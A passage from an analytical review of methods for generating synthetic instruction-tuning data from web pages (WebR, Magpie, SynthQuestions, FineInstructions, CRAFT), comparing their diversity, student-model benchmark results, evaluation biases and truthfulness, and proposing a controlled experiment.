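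Privacy can also conflict with the licence. CC BY-SA requires credit to the author by name, but a careful builder would keep names out of the training text. The builder can store the credit and a link to the post in a separate field that isn't used to train the student. If the author later removes the post, the builder can use the link to find and delete the examples, although this won't affect copies that other people have downloaded or models they have already trained.

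## How the methods have been compared

The risks of using outside material include leaked test questions, copyright claims and personal data. To assess the benefits, researchers have compared the variety of the resulting requests and the performance of student models trained on them.

### Variety with and without a source

Jiang and colleagues compared two versions of WebR with five other datasets. They drew 10,000 requests from each and calculated one minus the mean pairwise cosine similarity.

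| Dataset | Where the requests come from | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat | People's conversations with ChatGPT | 0.93 |
| WebR-Pro | Web pages, with GPT-4o-mini as the teacher | 0.93 |
| Magpie | Llama-3-70B-Instruct alone | 0.92 |
| WebR-Basic | Web pages, with Llama-3-70B-Instruct as the teacher | 0.91 |
| Evol-Instruct | A model's more complicated versions of seed requests | 0.88 |
| OpenHermes | A mixture of existing datasets | 0.87 |
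| WebInstruct | Questions extracted from web pages | 0.84 |

*Magpie* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) uses no outside material. Chat models receive conversations in a fixed layout, so Xu and colleagues gave Llama-3-Instruct only the marker that opens a user's turn. The model continued with a request of the kind a user might send, then answered it in a second call. They repeated this until they had four million pairs, at a cost of $0.12 to $1.10 per thousand.

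WebR-Basic and Magpie used the same teacher and had nearly the same score, so a teacher doesn't need a web page to write varied requests. Using web pages doesn't guarantee variety either, since WebInstruct came last even though Jiang and colleagues ran it on the same pages as WebR. Small gaps in this table mean little because duplicates barely affect the score.

Magpie's variety may still come from outside data, through the chat model's own training. Xu and colleagues suspect that a chat model retains an implicit memory of the requests in its training data, which for Llama-3-Instruct included over ten million examples. If so, Magpie recovers the mix of requests that Meta chose, including its gaps. More than half of the requests from the 70-billion-parameter model asked for information, and few called for reasoning. A student model trained on a filtered selection scored 47.9% on GSM8K, a school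 mathematics test. Having noticed the gap, Xu and colleagues told the chat model that it was a chatbot for particular subjects and generated 150,000 more requests about mathematics, code and reasoning, without using an outside source. Adding these raised the score to 63.1%.

Zhu and colleagues report that SynthQuestions had the highest Vendi score of the synthetic datasets they compared, though they show the scores only in a chart. It also had the most varied vocabulary of these datasets, scoring 77.2 on MTLD, which is roughly the average number of words a text can run before repetition pushes the share of distinct words below a fixed level. WildChat, which comes from real users, scored 86.6. MAmmoTH2, a set of ten million pairs made with the WebInstruct method, scored lowest at 53.0. So two research groups found little variety in questions extracted from web pages, one using the original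 data and the other its own reproduction.

SynthQuestions' variety may not come entirely from the pages, because Zhu and colleagues also selected the best requests from each topic. They did not include Magpie in the comparison.

*Generative Data Refinement* (Jiang, Araújo and colleagues, 2025) tests more directly what a source contributes. The researchers had Gemini 1.5 Pro rewrite 100,000 pairs of messages from a notoriously abusive 4chan board to remove the abuse, and also write 100,000 short conversations from a prompt alone. They then measured the overlap in two-word sequences between random pairs of texts. It averaged 0.0037 for the original messages, 0.0038 for the rewritten ones and 0.012 for the conversations written from a prompt. On a map of embeddings, those conversations also formed several dense clusters, while the rewritten messages spread out like the originals.

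Rewriting therefore seems to preserve nearly all of a source's variety. The result is weaker evidence of how varied free generation can be, since all the made-up conversations came from one prompt, and Magpie shows how much the prompt matters. Chatbot conversations may also be more alike than message board arguments, whether people or models write them.

### More pages, few new kinds of request

Patel and colleagues counted how many of their 18 million templates FineInstructions used at least once as the number of web documents grew. The count roughly followed a power law:

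different templates ≈ 16,891 × (number of documents)^0.24

A thousand times as many documents therefore gives only about five times as many templates, because 1,000^0.24 is 5.2. Doubling the number of templates would take about 18 times as many documents.

The formula is approximate. The finished dataset has 1.08 billion pairs, or some 360 million documents at about three pairs each. The formula gives 1.9 million templates for that many documents, but the dataset uses 4.3 million. At the largest scale, the number of templates may grow faster than the formula gives, though still far more slowly than the number of pages.

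New pages still add subjects even when they add no templates. For example, the template "Does (an organism) harm (a type of plant)?" can produce a question about lichens from one page and about ivy from another. No template accounts for more than 0.09% of the pairs, so the common ones don't dominate. But a builder who wants new kinds of request will probably get more from a new collection of users' questions than from another billion pages.

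### The same teacher and 100,000 examples each

Varied requests are only useful if student models learn more from them. In the best-controlled comparison of web-based methods, Jiang and colleagues used Llama-3-70B-Instruct as the teacher and Llama-3-8B as the student for every dataset in the table below. Each dataset had 100,000 examples, the training settings were the same, and each score is an average over five training runs. All the methods except Magpie started from the same web pages.

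| Method | Where the answer comes from | AlpacaEval 2 | IFEval | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebR | The teacher, with the page in view | 25.33 | 41.40 | 28.17 |
| Magpie | The teacher's memory | 23.62 | 33.83 | 24.15 |
| DoG-Instruct | The page, rewritten | 11.75 | 36.60 | 20.84 |
| Instruction backtranslation | The page, unedited | 5.24 | 26.85 | 13.65 |
| WebInstruct | Answers found on the page | 3.43 | 18.99 | 10.00 |
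| No fine-tuning | | 0.18 | 16.26 | 7.31 |

AlpacaEval 2 uses a GPT-4 model to compare the student's responses with those of GPT-4 Turbo, and corrects for length. IFEval uses a program to check whether responses follow instructions such as a word limit. The average also includes Arena-Hard and MT-Bench, both of which use a judge model.

Backtranslation probably did badly because its answers keep the adverts and personal stories from the web pages. DoG-Instruct removes much of this material but keeps most of the page's words, and it scores between backtranslation and WebR. A judge model may give higher scores to text that sounds like a chatbot, which would exaggerate the gap. This bias can't explain the whole gap, because backtranslation also trailed on IFEval, which doesn't use a judge model.

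WebInstruct's low score is a poor guide to what the method can do, because it needs pages that already contain questions and answers, and these were ordinary pages. In Zhu and colleagues' comparison, Llama-3-8B trained on the original MAmmoTH2 data scored 18.5 on AlpacaEval 2, over five times the reproduction's score. The original data had a hundred times as many pairs, and that model was also fine-tuned further on mathematics and code. Researchers who reproduce a competitor's method in their own setup can easily make it look worse than it is, even unintentionally.

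About three-quarters of WebR's four-point lead over Magpie in the average score comes from IFEval, which the average counts twice, using two versions of its score. MT-Bench has very little weight in the average because its scores run only to 10. Jiang and colleagues had told their teacher model to put constraints on style and format into the requests, so WebR's students had practised much the same skill that IFEval tests. On AlpacaEval 2, WebR led by only 1.7 points.

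Changing the teacher made a bigger difference than switching between Magpie and WebR. When GPT-4o-mini answered Magpie's requests, the average rose by 5.8 points to 29.95. WebR's average with GPT-4o-mini was 33.71.

Jiang and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini answer 100,000 requests from existing datasets, including conversations with real users. Training on this set gave a score of 31.29. Training on a mixture of half its examples and half of WebR's gave 35.60, higher than either set alone at the same size. Combining sources clearly helped here, unlike in the OpenThoughts experiments with reasoning data. WebR's advantage over the existing requests depended on the model being trained. A Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters did slightly better with the existing requests on most measures, while one with 14 billion did better with WebR on all of them.

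### When every page becomes an answer

WebR normally uses a third of its pages as material for answers and the rest for rewriting tasks. Jiang and colleagues varied this ratio, using GPT-4o-mini as the teacher model, and tested the student models on MMLU.

| Share of pages used as material for answers | MMLU |
|---|---|
| None | 58.79 |
| One-third (WebR's choice) | 61.15 |
| Half | 60.60 |
| Two-thirds | 57.76 |
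| All | 52.68 |
| No fine-tuning | 60.56 |

When every page was used for an answer, the student scored almost eight points lower than it had before fine-tuning. Jiang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that this part of WebR helps with instruction-following and question answering. They also credit its revision step with improving "knowledge acquisition".

The first half of that conclusion has some support. Compared with rewriting tasks alone, answers based on pages raised AlpacaEval 2 from 29.2 to 33.4 and IFEval from 39.6 to 42.5. But the claim about knowledge is hard to reconcile with the drop in MMLU, which the paper doesn't discuss.

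Factual forgetting is one possible cause, since these answers train the student on facts from the pages without including the pages in its prompt. Another ablation is evidence against this. When Jiang and colleagues skipped the revision step in the normal mixture, so that the answers came only from the teacher's memory, MMLU fell from 61.15 to 59.83. If facts from the pages had caused the damage, removing them should have helped. But that test changed only a third of the examples, and the harm may appear only when a larger share of the examples contains such facts.

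The student model may also have become worse at choosing from a list of answers. Patel and colleagues found that models trained only on question-answer pairs gave long answers and assigned low probabilities to short ones, which makes some multiple-choice tests unsuitable. Asking the MMLU questions without the options would help show whether the student lost knowledge or only adapted to a different answer format.

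### The same number of tokens

Patel and colleagues trained models from scratch, so they equalised tokens instead of examples. Each model had 1.8 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens. The tokens came from either plain web text or text that one of several methods had produced from the same documents. The main test was MixEval, which takes its questions from many existing benchmarks, but mostly from TriviaQA, MMLU and DROP, a reading-comprehension test. GPT-5 mini graded the replies against reference answers.

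| Training data | MixEval | TriviaQA part | MMLU part | DROP part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain web text | 24.0 | 20.4 | 28.0 | 13.6 |
| Rephrased web text | 22.8 | 16.8 | 29.7 | 14.0 |
| Nemotron-CC's mixture of tasks | 24.5 | 20.3 | 27.8 | 13.7 |
| Nemotron-CC's questions and answers | 27.1 | 23.0 | 33.5 | 19.9 |
| FineInstructions | 33.0 | 20.9 | 45.2 | 38.0 |

FineInstructions had the best overall score by a wide margin, and a judge model preferred its responses to the plain-text model's in 63.6% of comparisons. Nearly two-thirds of the gain over plain text came from MMLU and DROP, which make up 29% of MixEval's questions. TriviaQA, the most direct test of recall, makes up a third of the questions but accounts for about 2% of the gain, and Nemotron-CC's questions and answers produced a better score on it than FineInstructions did. Patel and colleagues attribute the overall result to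 better absorption of knowledge, but these differences between benchmarks suggest another explanation.

Much of the gain probably came from learning how to respond to a question. The plain-text model's 28.0% on MMLU is close to the 25% expected from guessing. On MixEval, a FineInstructions model with 300 million parameters scored 31.9%, almost as much as a plain-text model with 7 billion (33.0%). The smaller model probably stored fewer facts than one over 20 times its size.

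Developers normally fine-tune a model trained on plain text on instructions before anyone uses it. The SYNTH team did so in its comparison with plain Wikipedia, but Patel and colleagues did not. They acknowledge that this may seem to give their method an unfair advantage, and reply that the rival methods also turn documents into requests and answers. But the rivals usually put their questions after the document, while FineInstructions presents each question alone, as most of the tests do.

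Recall did improve on a smaller collection of 23 billion tokens, which the models went through four times. Models trained on FineInstructions scored 13.2% on TriviaQA, compared with 3.2% for plain text, and 31.7% on MixEval, compared with 17.8%. Turning text into questions may help a model learn facts when it has less text to learn from, but the benefit almost disappeared on the larger collection.

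### Taking the source away

Zhu and colleagues tested whether SynthQuestions needed its web pages. They gave Llama-3-70B-Instruct examples of good human requests, but no page, imagined user or motive, and had it write 100,000 new requests. They chose the examples at random in one version and picked ones with similar meanings in the other.

| Requests used to train Llama-3-8B | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K |
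|---|---|---|
| SynthQuestions | 15.63 | 58.30 |
| SynthQuestions without pages on mathematics or code | 15.50 | 50.34 |
| No pages, similar examples | 10.85 | 45.26 |
| No pages, random examples | 10.64 | 43.77 |

This is the best evidence in these studies that pages improve requests. The requests written without pages did worse even though they came from a larger model than Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which SynthQuestions used. About half of the gain in mathematics came from including pages on mathematics and code, which a builder could have chosen on purpose. Zhu and colleagues removed the pages, imagined users and motives all at once, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the pages from that of the other two.

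As with templates, adding examples brought diminishing returns. Increasing SynthQuestions from 100,000 examples to a million raised the student's AlpacaEval 2 score from 15.6 to 18.9.

*CRAFT Your Dataset*, by Ziegler, Köksal and colleagues, compares CRAFT, which uses source documents, with Self-Instruct and Evol-Instruct, which don't. CRAFT starts from a few worked examples of a single task, such as answering biology questions. It searches 383 million documents, including Wikipedia, Stack Exchange and general web pages, for texts that resemble the examples. Mistral 7B Instruct then turns each text into a new example. Ziegler and colleagues started all three methods from the same eight worked examples and generated between 100 and 25,000 new ones with each.

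Models trained on CRAFT data did better than those trained on Evol-Instruct data on every task and at every dataset size. Self-Instruct data sometimes matched CRAFT's at 100 or 500 examples. At 5,000 and 25,000 examples, CRAFT did better on every task except common-sense questions at 25,000. This exception is plausible because people rarely write down common knowledge, but a teacher model can generate it without a source text.

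CRAFT's scores also depended less on the worked examples it started from, apparently because its large collection of documents makes up for weak ones. Ziegler and colleagues tried examples of their own, examples from existing datasets and examples generated by a model. With 25,000 generated examples, the standard deviation of the scores averaged 1.57 for CRAFT, 3.53 for Evol-Instruct and 4.31 for Self-Instruct.

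A source helps less once the relevant documents run out. For recipes, CRAFT's student models got worse as the data grew from 100 examples to 25,000. Ziegler and colleagues found that the search returned pages that were less relevant, which led to instructions that were vague or merged several dishes into one. Results for the other two methods also declined, so poor search results may not be the only reason.

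### Tests that favour one side

Training data can resemble a test without containing any of its questions. Zhu and colleagues chose requests using seven criteria adapted from Arena-Hard, which was also one of their two main tests. The requests in SynthQuestions therefore tend to be the kind that Arena-Hard's creators preferred, which partly explains its score of 15.4, against 3.0 for GenQA.

Ziegler and colleagues dealt with a similar problem by using a second set of tests. A student trained on 1,192 human-written biology questions scored 92.7% on test questions from the same collection, while CRAFT's student scored 80.4%. The human-written training and test questions had a 16.6% overlap in five-word sequences, compared with less than 0.4% between CRAFT's training data and its tests. On four biology and medical subjects from MMLU, the student trained on human-written questions averaged 65.8%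 and CRAFT's averaged 66.5%. CRAFT had about 20 times as many examples, so the MMLU result doesn't show that its questions were individually as good.

Response length can also decide a comparison. Zhu and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen2.5-14B on 100,000 examples from SynthQuestions and another on 100,000 from OpenHermes. The SynthQuestions model scored higher on plain AlpacaEval 2 (22.2% against 13.2%) but slightly lower on the version that corrects for length (24.3% against 24.9%). SynthQuestions examples are more than twice as long (802 tokens per turn against 346), which probably taught the model trained on them to write longer responses.

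### What the studies measured

| Method | Variety of the data | Performance of the student | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebR | Similarity of embeddings | AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard, MT-Bench, IFEval, MMLU and other benchmarks | Not measured directly |
| Magpie | Map of embeddings, distance to the nearest neighbour | AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard, WildBench, MMLU and other benchmarks | TruthfulQA |
| SynthQuestions | Vendi score, MTLD | AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard, IFEval, MMLU and other benchmarks | Not measured directly |
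| FineInstructions | Number of templates | AlpacaEval, MT-Bench-101, MixEval | Not measured directly |
| CRAFT | Not measured | Multiple-choice questions, a judge's preferences for summaries and recipes | Comments on selected examples |
| Generative Data Refinement | Shared word pairs, distance between embeddings | Questions about facts in the source text | Recall of the source, right or wrong |

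Most of these scores measure which response a judge prefers or how many benchmark questions a student gets right. Benchmarks such as MMLU test knowledge, but they don't count false statements in a long answer. A student could improve on every benchmark in the table even if its long answers contained many more made-up details.

Preference scores can also differ greatly when truthfulness scores don't. In the Magpie paper, Xu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on several datasets. The model trained on UltraChat scored 8.3 on AlpacaEval 2 and the one trained on filtered Magpie data from the larger teacher scored 25.1, but their TruthfulQA scores were 52.8 and 52.5. TruthfulQA was the only test of truthfulness in the comparison, and it doesn't cover obscure facts.

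CRAFT shows why a few selected examples are not enough to compare methods. Ziegler and colleagues criticise a Self-Instruct question whose marked answer says that prokaryotic cells, such as bacteria, have no cell wall, when most of them do. They contrast it with two CRAFT questions that they consider correct. But one of the two gives the date of the first stromatolites, layered rocks built by microbes, as about two billion years ago, although the oldest known ones are roughly 3.5 billion years old. A model trained on this question only has to name the organism, so it could answer correctly and still learn the wrong date.

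Some researchers have measured factual accuracy. *It's All Training* checks student models' descriptions against Wikipedia, and FLAME does the same for biographies. Yang used a judge model to count factual errors in the training data itself, but did not measure how many the student model learned.

*Generative Data Refinement* includes a small test of how rewriting text affects what a model learns from it. Jiang and colleagues invented 10,000 companies, each with a public description and a private future chief executive's name. A model trained on the original text answered 32% of the questions about public facts and 26% of those about private ones. A model trained on the rewritten text answered 25% and 0%. Rewriting removed the private facts as intended, but it also seems to have reduced the model's recall of public facts by about a fifth. A builder who rewrites pages to protect privacy should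 check for this loss.

### How to isolate the effect of a source

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the source on a student's truthfulness. WebR and Magpie differ in their requests as well as their answers. LaMini-LM used the same teacher with and without Wikipedia topics, but had no suitable test of truthfulness. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* comes closer. It compares students trained on human-written documents with students trained on model-written documents about the same subjects, filters both sets for factual accuracy, and measures how often the students hallucinate. But the two sets of documents differ in style as well as in facts.

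A cleaner experiment would take one collection of pages and one teacher, and make four datasets:

| Dataset | What the teacher has when it writes the request | What it has when it writes the answer |
|---|---|---|
| A | A topic label taken from the page | Nothing but its memory |
| B | The page | Nothing but its memory |
| C | The same topic label, giving the same requests as A | A page that a search finds for the request |
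| D | The page, giving the same requests as B | The page |

Comparing A with B would show whether pages make the requests more varied and whether the student learns more from them. Comparing B with D would show the effect of grounding, because the requests would be identical. C would show whether grounding also works when the request didn't come from the page. The experimenters would need to keep the answers about equally long, use the same number of examples and training passes, and repeat the training several times.

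People should then check a sample of the answers against both the page and other sources, since the page may be wrong. The sample has to be much larger than the 50 answers per dataset in the DoG-Instruct study. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between that study's pooled error rates of 13% and 20%, they would have to check about 440 answers from each dataset. This would probably cost far more than generating the data, since four sets of 100,000 examples might cost less than $200 at WebR's rates.

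The researchers should test the students on newly written questions about three groups of facts: those in the training pages, those the student could already recall before training, and those about subjects absent from all four datasets. They should report right answers, wrong answers and refusals separately for each group. They should also sort the facts in the training answers by whether the student could recall them beforehand. If D makes the student produce more false statements than B does, this sorting would help show whether the new facts are the cause.
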